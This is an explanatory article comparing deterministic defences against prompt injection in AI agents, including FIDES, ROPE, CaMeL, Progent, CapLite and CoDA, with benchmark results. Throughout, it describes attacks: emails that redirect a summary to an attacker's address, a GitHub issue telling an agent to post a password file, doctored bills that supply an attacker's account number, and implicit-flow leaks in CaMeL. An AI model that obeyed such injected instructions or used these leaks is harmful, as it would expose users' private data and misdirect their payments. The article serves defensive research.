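The injection never reaches a model that can call tools. The quarantined model may still follow it, but can only write a bad summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to leave the summary empty. A stranger might also get a misleading claim or a link into the summary that the manager reads. A stricter policy could refuse untrusted email bodies, but then the assistant couldn't send this summary at all.

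Step 2 hides only the parts of a tool result that would make the context more restrictive. Trusted parts stay visible, so the planning model has more information to use than if the code hid everything.

The manager is still not permitted to read the stranger's email. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a policy that allows an email to be sent if *either* the recipients may read the contents *or* the call comes from a trusted context. The summary meets the second condition because the user asked for it. Payments, bookings and password changes required a trusted context, and adding people to a calendar event required both conditions.

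### When a yes or no is safe enough to reveal

The Project X plan is the same whatever the emails contain, but other tasks depend on the contents. If the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one, the planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request. The model can get this information by reading the variable that holds an email, but that puts the stranger's whole email into its context and makes the context untrusted.

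FIDES's design allows a narrower answer. The planning model asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of the answer, for instance yes or no. Constrained decoding, which lets a model output only tokens that fit a given format, then forces the quarantined model to keep to that type. The type becomes part of the label, and types have an order too:

yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

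The symbol ⊑ means "is at most as restrictive as". The order follows how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries three. A text of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 415 bits, easily enough for an instruction. A policy can therefore let the agent create the calendar event after it has seen an untrusted yes or no, but not after it has seen untrusted free text. The quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

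Relaxing the label is defensible if the user would accept the consequences of either answer. With the meeting question, the worst a stranger can do is add an unwanted event or block a real one. But one bit can be enough to cause serious harm. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice provided that the attached letter approves it, whoever writes the letter controls the payment, even though the planning model receives only "yes".

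Joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so twenty yes/no answers get the same label as one, although together they can select among about a million possibilities. A careful policy would also limit how many yes/no questions the agent may ask about untrusted data.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested three planners on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a static attack that names the tools the agent should call. The variable-passing planner in the table hides untrusted results, as FIDES does, but it has no quarantined model and cannot inspect a variable's contents. The researchers then reviewed the successes by hand because they disagreed with how AgentDojo had scored some cases.

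| Planner | No policy checks: AgentDojo's count | No policy checks: after review | With policy checks: AgentDojo's count | With policy checks: after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 | 152 | 20 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| FIDES | 23 | 21 | 3 | 0 |

With policy checks on, no planner allowed an attack that the researchers counted as real. With the checks off, FIDES allowed 21, because the planning model could read the contents of an untrusted variable and then continue acting. Costa and colleagues write that all planners allow practical attacks when the checks are off, but their review found none against the variable-passing planner, which never reads untrusted text.

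The basic planner's attack success rate also fell to zero with the policy checks on, so the checks provide the security in this test. FIDES's variables and quarantined model mainly let the agent finish more tasks under the same policies.

The reviewers set aside three kinds of case:

- **Miscounts.** One Slack attack tries to invite an outsider to the workspace. AgentDojo counts it as a success when the agent requests the invitation, even if the policy blocks it.
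- **Actions the policy permits.** One attack creates a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing. Others send Slack messages without links to people who may already read the contents.
- **Altered text.** One attack makes the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply to the user. It changes no tool call and leaks no private data.

The researchers were clearly right to exclude the miscounts. In the other two groups, the attacker did succeed, but the researchers excluded these cases because their policies don't forbid the outcome. "Zero successes" therefore means that no attack achieved an outcome the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues suggest that an application could mark untrusted text in a reply, so that the user knows a stranger may have influenced the hotel recommendation.

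The labels in this test were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

The policy for payments and bookings also ignored the labels on the arguments. It checked that the decision to pay came from a trusted context, but not where the account number came from. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the quarantined model copied an attacker's account number from a doctored bill, the policy would allow the payment. Costa and colleagues' general policy, which also requires trusted arguments, would block it. The confidentiality part of their formal guarantee, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out, ignores what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls.

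### ROPE: checking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, uses code to check whether each sensitive argument, such as a recipient or an account number, appears in a source that the attacker could not have written. It doesn't keep a context label, and the agent's model can read everything, including email from strangers.

Three kinds of source qualify. The first is the user's own request and identity. The second is content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the third is the user's own records, such as a shop's log of their past orders. ROPE works in four steps:

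1. **Setup.** Before the system goes into use, an LLM reads the tool descriptions, lists every sensitive argument and gives each a default rule. People review the list, and it then stays fixed.
2. **Routing.** For each task, another LLM call reads the user's request and trusted facts such as the contact directory. It identifies the sources the user named and changes any default that doesn't suit the task. It never reads emails, web pages or other tool results, so an injection can't influence it.
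3. **Tracking.** As the agent works, code records the origin of each text from the platform's own data, such as an email's verified sender. It ignores what the text claims about itself. A web page or file that anyone could have edited counts as untrusted as a whole.
4. **Checking.** Before any call that changes something or sends data out, code compares each sensitive argument with the sources its rule accepts. If a value doesn't match, the code blocks the call.

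The main rules are as follows.

| Rule | What the code accepts | Default use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A value from the user's request or identity | A new password |
| Sourced | The same, or a value from a source the user named | Recipients of emails and payments |
| Record | A value from the request, the user's identity or the user's records | The order to refund |
| Explicit | Nothing, unless the router fixes a target that the request names | Deleting a repository, booking a hotel |
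| Free | Any value | None; the router assigns it when a task needs it |

In the Project X example, the router can look up the manager in the contact directory and fix the recipient to her address. A hijacked model may request an email to the outsider, but the code blocks it because the address isn't the manager's. The default rule would block it even without a fixed recipient, because the outsider's address appears only in the stranger's email. The code still lets the agent send the summary to the manager, and the agent needs no quarantined model to write it.

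The code matches the whole name, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable. Rewording an injection can change which calls the model attempts, but the code still gives the same result for a given value.

A call can also be harmful even when its values pass the check. ROPE doesn't track who may read the body of an email, so a hijacked model could send the private message to the manager, whose address is acceptable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an injection may influence which accepted value the agent chooses or cause an unwanted action that uses one.

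The system also has to protect the records it trusts. If the agent could copy an attacker's account number into the user's payment records, a later check would accept it. Ma and colleagues therefore require any tool that writes to a trusted record to meet a rule at least as strict as the rules for the tools that later rely on that record.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attacked cases in which agents often have to change their plans along the way, static attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time against ROPE with four different agent models. Without a defence, they succeeded 37% to 62% of the time. Across AgentDyn and three AgentDojo suites, 51 attacks succeeded in roughly 3,400 cases:

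- In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user. This was the hotel recommendation that Costa and colleagues set aside, but here it counts as a success.
- In 21, the agent passed on harmful content, such as a phishing link, through a call with an acceptable destination.
- In 7, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write, and the router had lifted the restriction on it.

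The last kind is hard to prevent, as the doctored bill shows. In one harmless test task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment. If it had allowed that number, it would also have allowed an attacker's number in the same place, because both would come from the bill.

The router reads only trusted text, but it can still make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, used as the router, loosened two default rules across AgentDyn's 60 user tasks. The cheaper Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate for one agent model rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. When Ma and colleagues had the code discard every change that loosened a default, the rate fell to zero with all four routers they tried, though the agent then completed fewer tasks. They didn't test FIDES, so the results don't show which of the two systems is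 more secure.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental and documents it as available only in Python, with a .NET version to follow.

The announcement uses an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents in a comment. Reading the report makes the agent's context untrusted. If the model obeys, the code lets it read the file, which makes the context private as well. The code then blocks the comment, because the comment tool accepts only public data.

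This works only if the developer has described the tools correctly. There are two main jobs:

- **Label the sources.** A tool that fetches data should label each item it returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity", the level for personal data and credentials. A developer can also set one integrity label for everything a tool returns. If a tool has no label of its own, its output can inherit the labels of its inputs.
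- **Restrict the sinks.** A tool that acts on the world needs a setting that refuses calls from an untrusted context, a cap on how confidential the context may be, or both. In the GitHub example, the tool that writes files has the first and the comment tool has the second.

The framework then updates the labels and runs the checks automatically. By default, it also hides untrusted results in variables and, if the developer supplies a quarantined model, uses that model to process them. The quarantined model's output stays untrusted. The FIDES team's article presents extraction by constrained decoding as future work.

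Microsoft's announcement and documentation differ on what happens when a developer forgets to label a source. According to the announcement, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. According to the documentation, it treats the output as untrusted and public, and only an individual item without a label counts as trusted. With an unlabelled email tool, the first default would leave the context trusted after the agent read the stranger's email, so a check for an untrusted context would never stop anything. Under both defaults, unlabelled private data counts as public, so the confidentiality check would let the agent publish it.

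Developers can also choose what happens when a call breaks a policy. The framework can block the call or ask a person to approve it, showing which tool and label caused the problem. If the person approves an attacker's call, it goes ahead. A third mode lets every call through and records those that break a policy, so developers can try out the policies on an existing agent.

The services that supply the data can do some of the labelling. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add optional labels to the results of GitHub's own tools for agents. Text from public repositories is labelled public and untrusted, and text from private repositories is labelled private and trusted. This saves developers work, but it assumes that outsiders can't get text into a private repository. If an employee pastes in a stranger's bug report that contains an injection, the injection will be labelled trusted.

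## How do rules on an agent's plan and tool calls work?

Information-flow control depends on correct labels, because a stranger's text that is labelled as trusted passes every check. Other deterministic defences start from the user's request, which the stranger can't edit. A model uses the request to identify the actions the task needs, if possible before the agent reads any email, and code then limits the agent to those actions.

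### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design that FIDES and several other systems build on. In this design, a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text. Ordinary code, called the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

As in FIDES, variables hold the untrusted text and the privileged model receives only their names. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model's answer has to come from a fixed list of categories, code can check that it is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

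Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A hijacked summary can also trick the user, for instance into pasting private data into the attacker's website. But he expected asking the user to approve every action to work even less well, because people would soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

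### The right steps with the wrong address

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further weakness that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out in 2025. Suppose a user asks the agent to send their manager a summary of Project X and mentions that the manager's address is in one of the emails. The privileged model plans four steps: find the emails, summarise them, extract the address and send the summary.

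The stranger writes in the email that the manager has a new address, so the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The privileged model never receives the stranger's text, and the agent calls the right tools in the right order, but the summary goes to the attacker.

Separating the models protects the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order, so the stranger can't add a step that forwards the private message. The stranger can still change the data that passes between steps, so the agent also needs rules about that data.

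### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' own system, adds these rules. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For Project X, it might look like this:

```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the manager's address", emails, type=EmailAddress)
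send_email(recipient=address, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. Because the plan is a program, the interpreter can determine that `address` was derived from `emails` and the subject line was not, so it can label each value separately. A basic information-flow system has to give the model's whole context one label.

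The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record a value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. If the email policy requires a trusted recipient, the last line of the program fails, because `address` comes from emails that a stranger could have written. The system can then ask the user to approve the address. If the user had typed it in the request, it would have counted as trusted.

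A model makes the plan and extracts the values, but people write the policies and code enforces them. Willison welcomed the design because it doesn't rely on more AI for its security, though he worried about users having to maintain policies and approve actions.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. If the last step breaks a policy, the agent has already spent time and money on the earlier steps, and some of them may have had effects that are hard to undo. CaMeLoT is an extension that checks the plan before any tool runs:

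1. Code turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and the possible steps between them.
2. It marks each variable by origin. Anything from the quarantined model, or from a source that it can't confirm as trusted, counts as tainted.
3. A model checker, which is a program that explores every path through the map, tests the plan against a set of rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model can use it to repair the plan.

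The rules are in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. One of them is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. A similar rule for email would reject the Project X program before the agent opened any email. Temporal logic can also express requirements on the whole plan, for example that an agent on a security team must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and can't naturally express this.

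Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are available only while the plan is running. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo, so CaMeL's own checks stay on. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, without injections. Both systems allowed a working plan in 42 tasks and blocked the plan in 17. The systems disagreed on 16 tasks, and in the other 22 the plan didn't do what the user had asked.

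In a separate test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. The study is evidence that code can check plans earlier and against more kinds of rule. It doesn't report an ASR, so it isn't evidence that CaMeLoT stops more injections.

### Progent: permissions that can shrink but not grow

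Many tasks can't be fully planned in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". Nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it reads the email.

Progent leaves the plan open and restricts the agent's permissions. Its policy is a list of rules on tool names and arguments, such as "Slack messages may go only to alice". Code compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more:

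1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The LLM proposes permissions to read emails, look up the account and send Slack messages.
3. The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is alice. The LLM proposes to restrict Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this misleads the LLM, it proposes a permission to send email.

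An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, as in step 3, Progent applies it automatically. If it allows more, as in steps 2 and 4, someone has to approve it, so a stranger's text can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

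The solver can't distinguish the legitimate request in step 2 from the malicious one in step 4, because both are requests for new permissions based on an email. The approver has to decide whether to grant each one. Developers can send these requests to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, but approving them all removes the protection against a misled LLM. If the LLM's first policy already allows email to any address, the injection doesn't need a new permission.

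*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The criticism is fair for any set-up that applies updates without approval. Refusing all expansions would address the criticism, but then the agent couldn't finish Alice's to-do list.

In the developers' tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, whose scoring Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticised, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

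### IPIGuard and DRIFT

*IPIGuard* (2025) plans the tool calls as a graph. Before the agent reads any results, a model lists the calls that the task needs and draws an arrow from each call to any call that needs its result. The system then follows the graph and restricts new calls prompted by outside data. An injected instruction to forward a private message would need a call that isn't in the graph. But the model often has to leave arguments blank until earlier results arrive, so an attacker who influences those results may still be able to supply a wrong address.

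In *DRIFT* (2025), a model plans the expected sequence of tool calls and writes a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from the sequence, another LLM, the validator, decides whether to allow the departure. DRIFT's protection is therefore probabilistic wherever the validator makes the final decision. Another component looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request and deletes them from the agent's memory, much as a guard model would.

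| System | What a model decides | What code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | The steps, and what the variables contain | The privileged model never sees untrusted text |
| CaMeL | The program, and values extracted from untrusted text | The program's steps and hand-written policies on its values |
| Progent | The first policy and proposed updates | Every call must fit the policy, which can't expand without approval |
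| IPIGuard | The graph, and arguments left blank in it | Limits on calls outside the graph |
| DRIFT | The sequence, the checklist and whether a departure is acceptable | The planned limits, unless the validator accepts a departure |

### When a small model writes the rules

CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT all use code to enforce plans or rules that a model wrote. Their developers tested them mainly with large commercial models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) asked in *CapLite* whether these defences still work when the agent runs on a small model, which might also write the agent's rules.

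They tested 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. The attack was the benchmark's static text that presents the attacker's goal as an important message. They excluded 20 of the 949 attacked cases from the attack success rate because the attacker in those cases wanted only a sentence in the agent's reply. This left 929 cases per model, or 13,935 in total. The table also includes CapLite, their own defence.

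| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks | ASR | Models with a successful attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 16.7% | 15 of 15 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 4.9% | 14 of 15 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 3.1% | 13 of 15 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 1.5% | 11 of 15 | 28,100 |
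| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 0.1% | 3 of 15 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 0% | 0 of 15 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT all reduced the number of successful attacks, but none stopped attacks reliably. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, more attacks succeeded with Progent (38) and IPIGuard (71) than with no defence (33). With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, mainly because the agent did so little, completing fewer than 10% of its tasks.

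Because CaMeL's policies are hand-written, a bad program usually left the user's task unfinished and seldom let an attack through. Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks were on a single model. On eight models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten rounds of repair. For Granite-4.2-8B, the figure was 68%.

Larger models in the same family did no better at writing permissions. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the ASR rose from about 7% to 30% without a defence and from 3.0% to 14.2% with Progent. At both sizes, Progent stopped slightly more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

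These results show that code can enforce a policy perfectly and still let attacks through when the model that wrote the policy made a mistake. They don't refute Progent's guarantee. Xu and colleagues describe a version that updates the policy after every successful call, but they don't mention an approval step for expanding it. Small models are also a harder test than Progent's developers used.

### CapLite: rules from the tool descriptions

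CapLite doesn't ask a model to write any rules. It uses code to derive them from the tool descriptions and the user's request:

1. Code sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. "Get" and "search" suggest a tool that only reads, while "send" and "pay" suggest one that changes something or sends data out. The system refuses to use a tool that it can't classify.
2. Code marks the arguments that determine whom or what a write call affects, such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers. It leaves out free text, dates and choices from a fixed list. Web addresses are protected even in tools that only read, because fetching an address can send data to its owner.
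3. The model plans the task from the request and the tool descriptions alone. It can leave gaps for values it has to look up, but nothing can add, remove or reorder its write calls afterwards.
4. The model looks things up with up to ten read-only calls, which it can choose as it goes along.
5. Code collects possible values for each gap and the model picks one. For a protected argument, code offers only values that appear in the request. The model also writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
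6. Before each write call, code checks that every protected argument exactly matches a value in the request. If the user mentioned 100, for example, an amount of 1 doesn't match.

If a protected value appears only in a tool result, the user must confirm it before CapLite accepts it. In the original Project X request, the user wrote "my manager" instead of an address, so they would have to confirm the address. ROPE could look it up in a trusted contact directory, but CapLite accepts a protected value only if it is in the request or the user confirms it.

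Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. An injection can't add a write call or set a call's recipient, amount, object or destination to a value that the user neither stated nor confirmed. It can still affect the body of an email, the date of a payment or the agent's final reply. In one of the 20 cases left out of the ASR, CapLite repeated the attacker's sentence to the user. The guarantee also relies on accurate tool descriptions, since a tool described as read-only that also deletes files would get past the classification.

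### CapLite's results

No attack succeeded against CapLite in the 13,935 cases. This is expected because the attacks need actions that the rules forbid. The test therefore mainly checks that the code works as designed, and the protection should also hold for differently worded injections. In a separate audit of 25,452 runs, Xu and colleagues recalculated the rules from the logs, compared them with every executed call, and found no violations.

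They also tried three other static attacks on eight of the models. One names the tools the attacker wants the agent to use. The other two target CapLite's design. In a read attack, the injection instructs the agent to add private text to an attacker's web address and fetch that address, which needs no write call. In a lookalike attack, the attacker plants a record, such as a shared file, under the name the user gave in the request.

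| Attack | No defence | Progent | IPIGuard | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the tools (7,432 cases) | 1,304 | 410 | 358 | 1 | 0 |
| Read attack (168 cases) | 85 | 21 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookalike record (104 cases) | 49 | 32 | 43 | 2 | 0 |

Removing parts of CapLite shows which ones provide its security. Without the check on protected arguments, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the model could add write calls after reading tool results, 53 succeeded, because some attacks used only values already in the request. With a looser rule that accepted a record if its name matched a phrase in the request, the lookalike attack succeeded in 23 of 103 cases.

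For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran AgentDojo's built-in defences on the same eight models. With the important-message attack, 1,258 of 7,432 attempts succeeded with no defence, 1,229 with Spotlighting and 224 with an injection detector.

The price of CapLite's security is that the agent completes far fewer tasks. Its utility under attack was 29.0%, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent. Xu and colleagues examined 1,046 failures on tasks without an injection:

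- In 43%, the plan had missing or incorrect write calls.
- In 38%, nothing stopped the agent, but it still got the task wrong.
- In about 11%, a tool returned an error.
- In 8%, CapLite asked the user to confirm a value. Nobody answered in these tests, so a real user could have rescued some of these tasks.

Poor planning by small models, to which Xu and colleagues attribute most of the utility gap, can't fully explain it, because some of the most capable agents lost the most. Utility under attack fell from 84.4% to 33.2% on Qwen3.5-9B, and from 77.9% to 46.2% on the 35-billion-parameter model. An undefended agent can change its plan after each result, while CapLite must decide every write call in advance and can't repeat a step for each item it finds. CaMeL, whose programs can repeat steps this way, beat CapLite by 12 to 14 percentage points on two Gemma models that reliably wrote working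 programs.

However, CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, about 18% of what CaMeL used and fewer than the undefended agent. All the results come from AgentDojo, with one run of each configuration.

### Constrained diffusion agents

The systems above check a tool call after the model has written it. CoDA, the system presented in *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), applies the rules while the model is writing. Most language models write one token after another, but CoDA uses diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine the whole sequence over many steps.

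CoDA needs a policy that lists the permitted tools and restricts sensitive arguments. A person or an LLM writes it from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, and it then stays fixed. At each refinement step:

1. The model predicts a probability for every possible token at every position.
2. Code takes the most likely version of the sequence and finds the parts that the policy covers, such as a tool name or a recipient.
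3. Code rules out forbidden values in those parts and keeps the probabilities as close as possible to the model's own.
4. The model continues from the corrected probabilities, so the rest of the tool call can adapt to the change.

Suppose the model gives the recipient "Eve" a probability of 70%, "Alice" 20% and "Bob" 10%, and the policy allows only Alice and Bob. Code removes Eve and rescales Alice to 67% and Bob to 33%. A name can consist of several tokens, so the code compares complete names to prevent a mixture of two permitted ones.

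Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA against the kind of adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues used on probabilistic defences. The attacker could observe the agent's behaviour and revise the injection up to 100 times per case. The results below are for DiffusionGemma, the more capable of their two main models.

| AgentDojo suite | ASR, no defence | ASR, human-refined policies | ASR, LLM-written policies | Utility, no defence | Utility, human-refined policies |
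|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

The static attack had succeeded in only 5.3% of Slack cases with no defence, so the adaptive attacker was a much harder test. Enforcing the policies throughout also kept utility higher. When Cardei and colleagues enforced the same human-refined policies only at the last step, utility under the adaptive attack fell to 35.5% on Slack and zero on Banking.

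The human-refined policies are a best case. An LLM drafted each one, and people revised it over several rounds, in some cases using results from development tests. The LLM-written policies are closer to what a company could produce automatically for each request. Even strong models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5) wrote policies that let attacks through. On Banking, the ASR with a guardrail based on a prompted model was 6.3%, lower than with any of the three sets of LLM-written policies.

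On the other model, LLaDA-2 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded against LLM-written policies in 8% to 14% of Banking cases. They also succeeded in 3.7% of Slack cases with two of the three policy writers, which is one case per writer in a small sample.

A likely cause is how CoDA handles missing information. In Banking and Slack, if code can't find a permitted value for a sensitive argument, CoDA leaves that argument unrestricted. In Travel and Workspace, it withholds the tool until a permitted value is available. No attack succeeded there with LLM-written policies on either model. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, CoDA's Banking rules would therefore leave the recipient unrestricted, whereas CapLite would stop and ask the user.

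## What do enforced rules guarantee, and which attacks remain?

Deterministic defences guarantee that a tool call the policy forbids never runs, but this guarantee doesn't cover calls the policy allows. In the Banking tests of CoDA, code enforced the policy on every tool call, and some attacks still succeeded because the policy left the recipient unrestricted.

### Why a forbidden call never runs

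The guarantee follows from the way the application handles tool calls. In FIDES, the information-flow system, it rests on four steps:

1. When a tool returns data, code labels the data by its source, such as an email's verified sender. The wording of the data has no effect on the label.
2. When the agent combines data, code gives the result the join of the labels. More text can make the context label more restrictive, but never less.
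3. When the model requests a tool call, code applies the policy to the call, its arguments and their labels.
4. If the policy refuses the call, the program stops before it reaches the line that runs the tool. No other line runs tools.

If the stranger who emailed the Project X assistant could dictate the model's output word for word, they could request any tool with any arguments. But their email has already made the context untrusted, so code refuses every call that needs a trusted context. Rewording the email, translating it or sending it repeatedly can change the values in the requested call, but the context stays labelled untrusted.

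The claim therefore covers every case of a certain kind:

for every injected text *x* and every model *M*, if a tool call runs, the policy allowed it

Costa and colleagues treat the model as a parameter of the agent loop, and their argument does not depend on how the model behaves. It holds for a badly trained model, a future model and one that the attacker controls completely.

When an enforced rule forbids a call, an attacker's chance of making that call is zero, however often they try. A measured attack success rate (ASR) supports a much narrower claim, because it covers only the model tested and attacks like those in the test. Even if no attack succeeds in the test, the true rate could still be slightly above zero, and a persistent attacker can exploit that.

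Tests of deterministic defences are still useful because they can reveal bugs, missing labels and policies that allow harm. A successful attack means one of the assumptions behind the defence's security argument was false.

### Older ideas behind the check

This kind of argument is much older than LLMs. A 1972 report for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may use a resource. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A policy check in front of an agent's tools can meet all three requirements. An LLM judge in the same position can't meet the third, because nobody can work out how it will respond to every possible input.

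An agent's context label works like one version of the Biba integrity model from the 1970s, in which a program's level of trust falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. From then on, the program can't change anything that requires a higher level.

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Progent and CapLite apply this principle to each user request, which limits the harm that the calls still permitted can do. If the Project X assistant may write only to the manager, a hijacked model can send the manager an odd message but can't reach the outsider.

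### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Checking each call separately doesn't prove that nothing leaks, because an observer may learn something from the pattern of calls. The stronger property is called noninterference. Run an agent twice, on inputs that differ only in their secret parts. If the agent satisfies noninterference, everything an outsider can observe is the same in both runs:

if *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> have the same public parts, then public(run(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) = public(run(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

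The matching version for integrity requires the trusted results to be the same whenever the inputs differ only in their untrusted parts. In the Project X example, nothing the stranger wrote could then affect a decision that requires trust.

FIDES enforces a weaker property for secrets, called explicit secrecy, which applies only to the sequence of steps the agent actually took. It requires that if two sets of stored data have the same public parts, those parts are still the same after applying those same steps to both. It does not cover what an observer can infer from which steps the agent chose.

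For example, suppose an agent can read a private message and follows this program:

```
if message_mentions_merger:
    post(public_page, "Good morning")
```

On the path where the agent posts, it adds "Good morning" to the public page, whatever the message contains. On the other path, the page stays the same. Each path therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, and no secret text reaches the page. But anyone who knows the program can tell from the page whether the message mentions a merger, which violates noninterference.

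Costa and colleagues deliberately chose explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. They argue that noninterference would essentially stop an agent from using any tool with public effects once it had used a tool that might read secrets. Explicit secrecy is a common compromise, also used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones.

The gap affects secrets more than hijacking, because FIDES still requires the decision to make a payment to come from a trusted context.

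### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL would block the merger example, because it notices when a call depends on a secret condition. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that it misses a less direct version. The program below follows a pattern that researchers have known since the 1970s:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
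if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

Suppose the secret balance is 50,000. The program sets `low` to False, and CaMeL labels it secret because the change depended on the balance. The program then skips the next assignment, so `rich` keeps its value and its public label. CaMeL therefore treats the last condition as public and allows the email. If the balance is 5,000, `rich` becomes False and the program sends nothing. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000.

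This leak occurs because CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. The balance determined whether `rich` got a new label, so the label depended on the data it should have protected. An attacker can't add these lines directly, since CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's request. The leak requires a faulty plan or a way for the attacker's text to reach the planner.

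The other leak occurs when a plan fails. CaMeL then requests a new plan from the privileged model, using an ordinary loop that doesn't track data labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. Most information-flow systems allow one bit to leak per run, but each pass through the loop can leak a different bit, and twenty bits are enough to reveal a six-digit PIN. CaMeL censors the error messages between attempts, which reduces the problem but provides no formal guarantee.

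### A proof for every program

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such flaws. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. Developers write the retry loop in the same language, so labels follow the data from one attempt to the next.

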